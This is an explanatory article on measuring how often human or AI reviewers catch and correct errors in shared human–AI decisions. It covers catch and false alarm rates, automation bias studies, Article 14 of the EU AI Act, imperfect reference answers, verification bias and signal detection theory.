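# Measuring how often errors are caught and corrected when humans and AI systems decide together

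## What it means to catch an error in shared work

Many organisations now split tasks between a person and an AI system. For example, a radiologist may read a scan that software has already marked up, a programmer may review code from a language model, or a benefits officer may sign off a recommendation from a scoring system. These organisations usually assume that each party will catch some of the other's mistakes, so the pair will make fewer errors than either would alone. Researchers can test that assumption by counting how many errors were present before review, how many the reviewer stopped, and how many right answers the reviewer made wrong.

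Suppose an AI system at a lender reads borrowers' annual reports and fills in a form with figures from them, and a clerk approves or changes each figure. One borrower's operating costs for the year were €4.6 million, but the system copies the number from the previous year's column and enters €3.8 million. The figure is plausible and is under the right label, and nothing on the screen marks it as wrong. The system is the proposer, the party that produces an output first, and the clerk is the checker, the party that reviews it.

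### From the wrong figure to the right one

To correct the €3.8 million to €4.6 million, the clerk first has to open the report instead of just pressing "approve". Then she has to notice that something is off and identify what is wrong. Identifying the error can be difficult because 3.8 does appear on the page, one column over, and a clerk who finds it there may conclude that the system was right. To act, she needs a working button, permission to use it and some willingness to hold up the queue. She then has to enter the right figure, not the 4.9 from the row below. She has to do all this before the loan desk calculates the borrower's margin from the form.

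Each step can happen only if the one before it succeeded, so the success rates multiply. If each of the six steps succeeds nine times in ten, the clerk corrects about 53 of every 100 wrong figures. In a second invented example, the rates are uneven. Of 100 wrong figures, the clerk opens the source for 80, notices a problem in 60, works out what it is in 54, and rejects or changes 50. She enters the right figure for 45 of those, 40 of them in time. No step fails more than a quarter of the time, but 60 of the 100 errors still cause harm.

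Some offices let the checker send a figure back without saying what is wrong with it, so somebody else then has to identify the error.

Researchers who study human oversight describe much the same chain. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if they have the power to change something, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job. In the clerk's case, noticing and identifying depend on knowledge, and acting depends on power. Looking depends on self-control and intention, which weaken easily when the work is dull. Their example is someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.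 The clerk's power to reject is also a pseudo-option if rejections go into a queue that nobody reads.

### The quantities to count

Suppose the 100 wrong figures were in a batch of 1,000. The clerk also rejects or changes 45 of the 900 correct figures. She or a colleague restores 36 of these, and the other 9 end up wrong. The table lists the rates calculated from these counts.

| Term | Meaning | In the clerk's batch |
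|---|---|---|
| Proposer error rate, or prevalence of errors | Share of the proposer's outputs that are wrong | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, rejects or changes | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Repair rate | Share of caught errors that end in a right decision | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Correction rate | Share of wrong outputs that end in a right decision | 40 of 100 (40%) |
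| False alarm rate | Share of right outputs that the checker flags or rejects | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| False correction rate | Share of right outputs that the checker turns into wrong decisions | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| Override rate | Share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the checker changes or rejects | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) |
| Residual error rate | Share of final decisions that are wrong after checking | 69 of 1,000 (6.9%) |

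The clerk catches half the errors, but the share of wrong figures falls only from 10% to 6.9%, because she fixes some of them badly or late and adds a few errors of her own. A manager is most likely to have the override rate, since software logs it automatically. Almost half of her overrides changed figures that were right, so an override rate of 9.5% beside an error rate of 10% gives the false impression that she finds nearly every error.

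Psychologists often describe the same behaviour in terms of how people respond to advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as the clerk did with 50 figures, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as she did with 45. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly ambitious goals for oversight: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects and overrides errors, or the person and the system together do better than either alone. The third goal requires the checker to leave good outputs alone as well as stop bad ones.

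None of the rates can be calculated without a reference answer, the answer the scorer treats as correct. For the clerk's batch, it is the figure in the right column of the published report. Much other work has no such source. One way around this is to use a seeded error, a known error that someone places in the work on purpose to see whether the checker catches it. For example, a supervisor could change a correct 4.6 to 6.4.

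### Who checks whom

In the clerk's office, a human checks the AI's work. She sees the AI's proposed figure before forming her own view, so her approval is weaker evidence that the figure is correct than an independent second reading would be.

The office could also reverse the order, so that AI checks the human. The clerk types in the figures, and software compares them with the report and warns her about mismatches. She normally still decides what to do about a warning, so a detected error can survive if she dismisses it. She may also look less carefully once she knows the software is running, and so miss errors that trigger no warning.

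In another arrangement, the human and the AI system judge independently before anyone combines their answers. For example, a clerk and the system each extract a figure without seeing the other's, a program compares the two, and a third person settles any disagreement. The program finds mismatches, so nobody has to be alert to spot them. But if the clerk and the system both read the wrong column, their figures match and the error goes through. This is a joint miss, an error that both the human and the AI system fail to catch, and it can occur in the other arrangements too.

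Real workflows often include several checks. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software marks suspected bleeding on a head scan, a radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the mark and decides on treatment, and a senior radiologist audits diagnoses. An audit weeks later can improve the system or the routine, but it comes too late to correct the treatment decision for a patient whose bleed the software and the clinician both missed. Anyone reporting a catch rate for such a workflow has to specify which check it describes and by what deadline the correction had to arrive.

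### Automation bias and the 1999 flight task

Automation bias is a checker's tendency to follow an automated output, or to overlook what it fails to mention, even when contrary evidence is on the screen. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, then working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied it in simulated cockpits during the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) distinguished it from ordinary inattention by comparing error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid.

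Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into the red. Half worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the instruments were always accurate but the aid was not.

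The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. Missing an event because the aid gave no prompt was an omission error, and following a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted was a commission error. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one of them followed none.

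If the aid is the proposer and the student is the checker, students caught 59% of the events the aid failed to report and 35% of its wrong instructions. The first rate measures only noticing, because the experimenters counted any button press, even the wrong one, as a sign that the student had seen the event. More important than either rate, students without the aid noticed 97% of the same events, so the events were not hard to see.

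The aid still helped overall. In Skitka's report, the aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and the unaided students to 83.68. According to the published abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but that can only describe the events on which the aid failed. By subtraction, the aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. With a less reliable aid, the aided group could have done worse overall.

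On average the students put the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when it was really 94%, so naive faith in the machine does not explain the result very well. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the same problem among pilots, virtually all of whom shut down an engine after a false fire message in a related simulation. Afterwards they wrote that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

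The 1999 percentages come from people pressing buttons in a simple simulator, with six chances at each kind of error, and nobody should apply them to a clerk using a language model. Conti and Romeo (2025) have since reviewed the research on automation bias in present-day human–AI decision-making. Researchers can still use the 1999 method of giving people the same events with and without the aid, knowing in advance what the right response is.

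### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also mentions automation bias by name. Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses in fields such as education, asylum and criminal justice. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must enable the overseers to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive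 bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under EU product-safety law, according to *Article 113 Entry into force and application*.

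Most of Article 14's requirements correspond to steps in the clerk's chain. Understanding the system and interpreting its output help her notice and identify errors, and the power to override lets her act on them. But the article sets no minimum catch rate, no limit on false alarms, and no test a provider could use to show that overseers stop errors. A company could meet every requirement and still not know whether its reviewers catch 90% of wrong outputs or 20%.

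Knowing that people miss errors is a poor substitute for measuring how often they catch them. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task alone or in pairs, with different training. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The training did not reduce omission errors, and adding a second crew member made no detectable difference to either kind of error.

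That last result bears indirectly on another part of Article 14. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer, the organisation using the system, acts on it. An exception covers police, migration, border and asylum uses where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Skitka's pairs watched one display together, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. Separate verification may work better, but the article does not require anyone to test whether it does.

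Enforcement may not supply the missing measurements either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, where it also depends on individuals and on how the organisation arranges their work. They add that to show automation bias distorted a decision, a regulator would need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, which is difficult or impossible to establish for many oversight decisions.

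## Establish which decisions were wrong

Anyone who calculates a catch rate faces the same difficulty as the regulator, and first needs a written definition of an error and a reference answer for each output. Errors in the reference answers can change the measured catch rate by 30 percentage points, even when the checker does nothing differently.

### What counts as an error

The clerk at the lender approves single figures, but the loan desk uses whole forms. Suppose her 1,000 figures come from 50 forms, each form has two wrong figures, and she corrects one of them on each form. She has caught 50% of the wrong figures, but every form still reaches the loan desk with an error. If the office counted a form as caught whenever she fixed anything in it, her catch rate would be 100%. The office has to choose which unit to count before it starts, and the most useful unit is usually whatever the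 next person acts on.

Errors also differ in severity. A misspelt street name does little harm, while an €800,000 understatement of costs could change the loan decision. If 50 of the 100 errors are trivial and 50 are serious, a clerk who catches 45 trivial errors and 5 serious ones has the same overall catch rate as a clerk who catches 5 trivial errors and 45 serious ones. The office should grade each error by how it would affect the decision if nobody caught it, and report a catch rate for each grade. Whoever assigns the grades should not know which errors the clerk missed, because they may be tempted to call a missed error minor.

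Wrongly saying yes and wrongly saying no can also differ in how much harm they do. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied judges who either release an arrested person on a promise to return or demand cash bail. They assigned a loss of 1 to releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and left open the loss from demanding cash from someone who would have done neither. Whether an algorithm's advice improves the judges' decisions can depend on the size of that second loss.

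Some errors are factual, like a number taken from the wrong column. Others are errors of judgement, for example about whether a one-off restructuring charge belongs in operating costs. An office can settle many judgements in advance with written rules, but people then have to understand them. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people were asked to check emissions figures against company tables. Some of the errors were misread digits, and others counted as errors only under the task's written definitions. Where no rule settles a judgement, it is fairer to count it as an error only if it falls outside the range that qualified people would accept.

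Some cases have no single right answer. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), human reviewers examined benchmark answers that software had flagged as suspicious. They kept or corrected an answer when they could agree on one, and grouped the rest separately. An office can do the same, but it should publish the number of items it set aside. Checkers probably struggle most with these items, so leaving them out without saying so makes the catch rate look better than it is.

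### Where reference answers come from

A checkable fact is the best reference where one exists. Anyone can open the borrower's report and find the €4.6 million figure. But the report may contain a misprint, or the company may restate its costs a year later. The person who compiles the reference can also misread the page, for the same reasons the clerk can.

Finding the wrong decisions in work such as reading scans or grading essays usually takes several experts, who should judge each case independently before they discuss it. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* warns that unreliable expert readings make a medical test's measured accuracy too low, by an amount that depends on how common the disease is and how much the experts disagree. It recommends collecting several readings of the same case and calculating kappa, a measure of how much readers agree beyond what chance would produce. But a high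 kappa doesn't show that the experts are right, because they may all have learned the same outdated rule.

Experts may also make more mistakes on some kinds of cases than on others. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites research that found that labels in standard chest X-ray datasets were noisiest for the oldest patients. If a hospital used such labels to compare catch rates by age, its reviewers could appear to do worse on older patients only because the labels for those patients were less accurate.

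Later outcomes are a poor guide to whether a single decision was wrong, although they look more objective than a panel because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. If a lender correctly grants 100 loans that each carry a 5% risk of default, about five borrowers will default, but those five approvals were not mistakes. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes further problems. The recorded outcome is often a proxy, such as rearrest in place of reoffending. The decision can also change the outcome. If a patient recovers because a doctor acted on a warning, the warning may look false. And some outcomes are visible only after one of the possible decisions. A lender that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

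### Why a reviewer who saw the AI's suggestion cannot supply the reference

Work that the reviewers have already approved is the easiest reference to obtain, but it hides the errors they missed. If the lender treated the clerk's finished forms as correct, every wrong figure she let through would count as right, so her catch rate would be 100% however carelessly she worked.

Hiring new reviewers does not solve the problem if they also see the AI's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers, who sorted quotes from community conversations into themes. In the main experiment, on 200 quotes about health and vaccination, five people labelled each quote, and a label counted only if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by a language model, and others saw no suggestions. Majorities in the groups without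 suggestions chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, while majorities in the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 output against both sets of human labels. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies wrong labels or leaves out right ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For the theme "Health Education & Support", it scored 0.20 against the first set and 0.76 against the second.

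Some suggestions may have improved the labels, since sorting quotes into themes is subjective and the workers were not specialists. But the assisted labels cannot be used to check this, because the model helped produce them. Suggestions also influence experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' average agreement (kappa) with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they received its suggestions.

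The people who create the reference should therefore work from the source material, without seeing the AI's output or the checker's verdict. Five reviewers who see the AI's suggestions cannot replace one who works without them. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's labels in the interface in advance, all five people agreed with a suggested label 38% of the time, compared with 8% without help, so the AI's influence also made the reference look more reliable.

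### When the reference is wrong

Even an independent reference contains mistakes, which researchers call label noise. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, 50 of them wrong, and the checker has a true catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The reference is wrong on a random 3% of cases. Each of these mistakes makes a right answer look wrong or a wrong answer look right.

| | From the 50 wrong answers | From the 950 right answers | Total |
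|---|---|---|---|
| Look wrong against the reference | 48.5 | 28.5 | 77 |
| Look wrong, and the checker flagged them | 38.8 | 1.4 | 40.2 |

About 77 answers look wrong, but about 28 of them are right. The checker correctly leaves nearly all of those 28 alone, but the scorer counts each as a missed error. The apparent catch rate is therefore 40.2 out of 77, or 52%. Even a perfect checker would score only 63% against this reference. The apparent false alarm rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%, because 28 misplaced cases make little difference among more than 900.

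Mistakes in the reference distort the measured catch rate more as the AI improves. If the AI gave 200 wrong answers in 1,000, the same checker would appear to catch 72% of errors. If it gave 10, she would appear to catch 23%, because three-quarters of the apparent errors would be mistakes in the reference. An office that upgraded its AI system and kept the same reference could easily conclude that its reviewers had become careless.

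If the office knows how often the reference wrongly rejects a right answer, it can correct the result. It subtracts 3% of all 1,000 answers from the 77 apparent errors, which leaves 47. It also subtracts 3% of the 87.5 answers the checker flagged from the 40.2 apparent errors she caught, which leaves 37.6. Dividing 37.6 by 47 gives the true catch rate of 80%. The calculation is a rearranged formula that Staquet and colleagues devised for medical tests.

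The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If the office believed the reference was wrong on 2% of cases, the same counts would give a catch rate of about 68%. At 4% they would give 99%, and at 5% an impossible 133%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) found the same weakness in simulations. The formula worked well in general but could produce rates below zero or above 100% when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. The same problem can arise with AI systems, many of which have error rates well under 10%.

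The formula also failed in the simulations when the test and the reference tended to go wrong on the same patients. Such shared errors are likely in an office where the clerk and the expert trained together. They make the clerk look better, because a wrong figure that both people overlook is left out of the count, and a right figure that both object to counts as a caught error.

The choice of correction formula can change a result as much as correcting at all. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of 261 patients that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsies, which are also imperfect. The test appeared to detect 65% of cases before correction, 89% with Staquet's formula and 50% with another. In the simulations with independent errors, Staquet's formula was more accurate, so 89% is the better estimate if the errors in that study were independent.

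Offices increasingly use a language model as the reference because it is cheaper than experts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that. They propose having humans label a smaller calibration set to estimate how often the judge makes each mistake, then using those rates to correct the score. In one of their examples, with a judge of that quality, about 200 human labels bring the uncertainty interval under 10 percentage points. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak.

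Calibration also assumes that the judge is equally accurate everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human peer reviews, used 164 calibration pairs to correct an AI classifier's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. The classifier wrongly called about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar, so the researchers set any apparent similarity rate below 3.2% to zero. A judge that wrongly rejected 3.2% of correct decisions would likewise be useless for measuring an AI system that errs 1% of the time.

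When nobody knows the reference's accuracy, a study should report a range of results. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that reads head scans for stroke, recalculates its results for several plausible levels of reference accuracy. Improving the reference is often better. In the example of 1,000 answers, new experts could re-examine the 77 apparent errors without knowing which ones the checker flagged. If they identified all 28 that were not real errors, the measured catch rate would return to 80%.

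### When only some outputs have a reference answer

Checking every output takes a lot of work, so offices tend to investigate the ones someone has already questioned. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a checker flags 60 of those along with 40 correct ones. A senior colleague then audits all 100 flagged outputs but only a random 10% of the other 900.

| | Outputs | Really wrong | Audited | Found wrong in the audit |
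|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 40 | 90 | 4 |

The audit found 64 errors, of which the checker had flagged 60. That suggests a catch rate of 94%, when the true rate is 60%. The audit also inflates her false alarm rate from 4% to 32%, because it includes only 86 of the 860 right outputs that she left alone. Medical researchers call this distortion partial verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors usually order a biopsy only after a worrying test.

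Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised the standard correction, which uses the audited outputs in each group to estimate how many errors the whole group contains. Among the unflagged outputs, 4 of the 90 audited were wrong, which implies 40 errors in the full 900. The audit found all 60 errors among the flagged outputs. The corrected catch rate is therefore 60 out of 100 errors, or 60%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which doctors verify only some of the abnormal scans and some of the normal ones. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying the cancer rate in each group's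 biopsies to the whole group gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the scan detects 57% of all cancers.

The corrected catch rate depends heavily on a few missed cases. In the office audit, each error found among the 90 unflagged outputs stands for ten errors. The audit could easily have found two or six by chance instead of four, and the corrected catch rate would then be 75% or 50%. Cronin and Vickers found a published cervical cancer study of 435 women that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, with no missed cases in the verified sample. A single missed case would have cut that figure to 70%. In their simulation, a screening study of 5,000 people that verified only 10% of them was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

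Auditing more unflagged outputs reduces this uncertainty, but the audited outputs also have to resemble the rest. The correction works only if nothing except the checker's verdict affects which outputs are audited, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". A random audit of approved work satisfies it. If a supervisor instead picks approvals that look suspicious, the audit will find more errors than a random sample would, and extrapolating from it to all approvals will understate the checker's accuracy. A more elaborate version of the correction can account for the supervisor's reasons if they are recorded, such as the size of the loan, but it can't account for a hunch.

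Using a better reference for flagged outputs than for unflagged ones causes a related problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and researchers relied on a weaker standard for the other 74. An office does something similar if it has an accountant recheck every figure a clerk rejects but counts the figures she approves as right unless a customer complains. The clerk's catch rate will look too high, because many of the errors she approved will never produce a complaint.

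### When the decision hides the outcome

An auditor can always check an approved figure against the report, but when a lender refuses a loan, there is no repayment record to check. If an officer refuses 50 loans that the AI recommended, anywhere from none to all 50 of the refusals may have prevented a default. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. It also affects bail decisions, since a person in jail has little chance to miss court or commit a new crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive in decisions that screen people in or out.

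The simplest remedy is to compare refused applicants with similar applicants who got loans. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. Every group of people with the same recorded characteristics must include some who got loans, and within each group, those who were refused must be as likely to repay a loan as those who got one. The second condition is doubtful whenever the officer sees something the data lack, such as evasive answers in an interview. In that case the paper offers only a range of possible results, for certain ways of weighing errors.

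Another remedy uses differences between decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced contraction, a method that compares an algorithm with human judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and let the algorithm choose the 20 riskiest to detain. They then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. If fewer of the algorithm's group offend, it has chosen better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar cases, for example because a court assigned cases at random. It also leaves out the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation in a more general statistical framework.

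*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes for types of case where the experts consistently agree. This may help train an algorithm, but it is a poor way to find human error because it assumes the experts are right whenever they agree.

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions by randomising whether the judge sees the algorithm's advice. Suppose 1,000 defendants go before a judge who has the advice and 1,000 before a judge who does not. With the advice, the judge releases 600 people without cash bail who then behave, and 100 who do not. Without it, the numbers are 620 and 130, so the advice prevented 30 wrong releases. Nobody can observe how many people had to post cash unnecessarily, but random assignment means that about the same number in each group would have behaved if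 released. The judge with the advice released 20 fewer of these people, so the advice led to about 20 more needless demands for cash. If needless bail counts as twice as bad as a wrong release, the advice did more harm than good.

The study applied the method to about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk-scoring formula recommended either cash bail or release. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of hearings when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate. The method requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw the score, because that knowledge could affect their behaviour. It also defines the right decision purely by what a person would do if released without bail, so cash bail counts as correct for someone who would have committed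 a crime with or without it.

The experiment measures only the change in errors. In the invented example, the difference would be 10 errors per 1,000 cases whether the judges had made 150 errors or 300. The experiment also cannot establish how many of the algorithm's wrong recommendations the judges caught, because the outcomes needed to identify those recommendations are still missing.

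## Calculate the rates

An office that has a reference answer for every output can sort the outputs into a two-by-two table. Suppose the lender's system has improved and now gets 5% of its figures wrong, and the office compares 10,000 figures with the borrowers' reports.

| | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects or changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure is wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Figure is right | 8,835 | 665 | 9,500 |
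| Total | 9,035 | 965 | 10,000 |

The rows give the clerk's rates. She caught 300 of the 500 wrong figures, a catch rate of 60%, and rejected 665 of the 9,500 right ones, a false alarm rate of 7%.

The columns show how often she was right to reject or accept a figure. Of the 965 figures she rejected, 300 were wrong, so 31% of her rejections were justified. Of the 9,035 she accepted, 200 were wrong, or 2.2%. These percentages depend on the system's error rate as well as on how well she checks. If the system got 2,000 of the 10,000 figures wrong and she checked exactly as well as before, 68% of her rejections would be justified. An office that tracked only this percentage would wrongly conclude that her checking had improved a lot.

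The remaining rates depend on what happened after she rejected a figure. Suppose 270 of the 300 errors she caught were eventually corrected. The repair rate is then 90%, and the correction rate is 54%. Of the 665 right figures she rejected, somebody restored 380 and 285 ended up wrong, so her false correction rate is 3% of all the right figures. The final forms therefore contain 515 errors, compared with the 500 the system made. These include 200 she missed, 30 she caught but failed to fix, and 285 she introduced.

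### When review adds more errors than it removes

The same sum works for any checker. Let p be the proposer error rate, d the catch rate, r the repair rate and f the false correction rate. The correction rate is d·r, so the original errors that remain make up p(1 − d·r) of all outputs. The checker's new errors make up (1 − p)·f. Together they give:

residual error rate = p(1 − d·r) + (1 − p)·f

Without any review, the error rate would be p. Review helps only if the residual rate is lower than that:

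p − p·d·r + (1 − p)·f < p

Subtracting p from both sides leaves the break-even condition:

p·d·r > (1 − p)·f

The left side is the share of outputs that review corrects, and the right side is the share that review makes wrong. For the clerk, p is 5%, d is 60%, r is 90% and f is 3%. Her review corrects 2.70% of outputs and introduces errors into 2.85%, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.15%.

The clerk corrects almost as many figures as she spoils because she is 18 times as likely to correct a wrong figure as to spoil a right one (54% against 3%). But right figures outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she would need a ratio above 19 to reduce the number of errors. If the system's error rate fell to 1%, she would need a ratio above 99. With her rates unchanged, 3.43% of final figures would then be wrong, more than three times as many as if nobody had checked them. If the system's error rate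 were 10%, her checking would reduce the share of wrong figures to 7.3%.

Her rates may change when the system does, so an office should measure them again after an upgrade. It should also look at false corrections before it asks her to catch more errors. Cutting her false correction rate from 3% to 2% would remove 95 errors from the 10,000 figures. To remove as many by catching more, she would have to raise her catch rate from 60% to 81%. Requiring her to note the page and line that support each change may be easier.

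### Accuracy, agreement and override rates

Offices and researchers often report simpler numbers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. None of these numbers measures how many of the AI's errors people stopped.

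The next table compares the clerk with three invented colleagues who check the same 10,000 figures. Accuracy here means the share of figures that the clerk correctly accepted or rejected.

| Clerk | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original clerk | 60% | 7% | 9.7% | 91.4% |
| A clerk who accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| A clerk who rejects 965 figures at random | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 86.3% |
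| A more suspicious clerk | 80% | 20% | 23% | 80% |

The clerk who accepts every figure has the highest accuracy but catches no errors. When 95% of figures are right, anyone can be 95% accurate by approving them all. The accuracy of final decisions has the same problem, because it mostly reflects how good the AI was to begin with.

The override rate is the same for the original clerk, who catches 300 errors, as for one who rejects figures at random and catches about 48. The agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it does not show missed errors either. Neither do the approval rates that coding tools record.

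### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to reject

The suspicious clerk catches more errors than the original clerk, but she also rejects nearly three times as many correct figures. She may be better at spotting errors, or she may just be more willing to reject any figure. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two explanations.

In the theory, each figure looks more or less suspicious to the checker. Wrong figures look more suspicious on average, but some look ordinary, and some right figures look odd. The checker rejects any figure whose suspiciousness exceeds her threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and raises more false alarms, even though she is no better at telling right figures from wrong ones.

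Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong figures arouse and the average that right figures arouse, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, or c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. If H is the catch rate and F is the false alarm rate, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84, 60% into 0.25, 20% into −0.84 and 7% into −1.48.

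| | Suspicious clerk | Original clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 7% |
| d′ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.25 + 1.48 = 1.73 |
| c | 0 | 0.61 |

The two clerks are about equally good at telling right figures from wrong ones. The original clerk has the higher c, so she has to be more suspicious of a figure before she rejects it.

Suppose both clerks fix 90% of the errors they catch, but also make a correct figure wrong in three of every seven false alarms. The lender would then be left with 515 wrong figures in 10,000 from the original clerk and about 954 from the suspicious clerk. A manager who compared only catch rates would choose the suspicious clerk, who catches a larger share of the errors.

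*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The distinction between d′ and the threshold helps an office choose a remedy. Checkers with a low d′ need better information, more time or more knowledge of the subject. If d′ is adequate but the threshold is in the wrong place, different instructions or incentives may be enough. Warning people that the AI makes mistakes might raise their catch rate merely because they reject more outputs, so anyone testing such a warning should measure false alarms too.

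The same measures work for AI checkers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account, in varying detail, of the checks the recommending system had supposedly done. The five models' catch rates stayed between 99.3% and 100%, but one model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account became more detailed.

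The models named the broken requirement in 98% of their catches, so they had found the actual errors. One model also rejected 96% of the good recommendations (its false alarm rate), which would make it useless as a filter. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was on the screen, so the near-perfect catch rate may not hold for errors whose evidence a checker has to look for.

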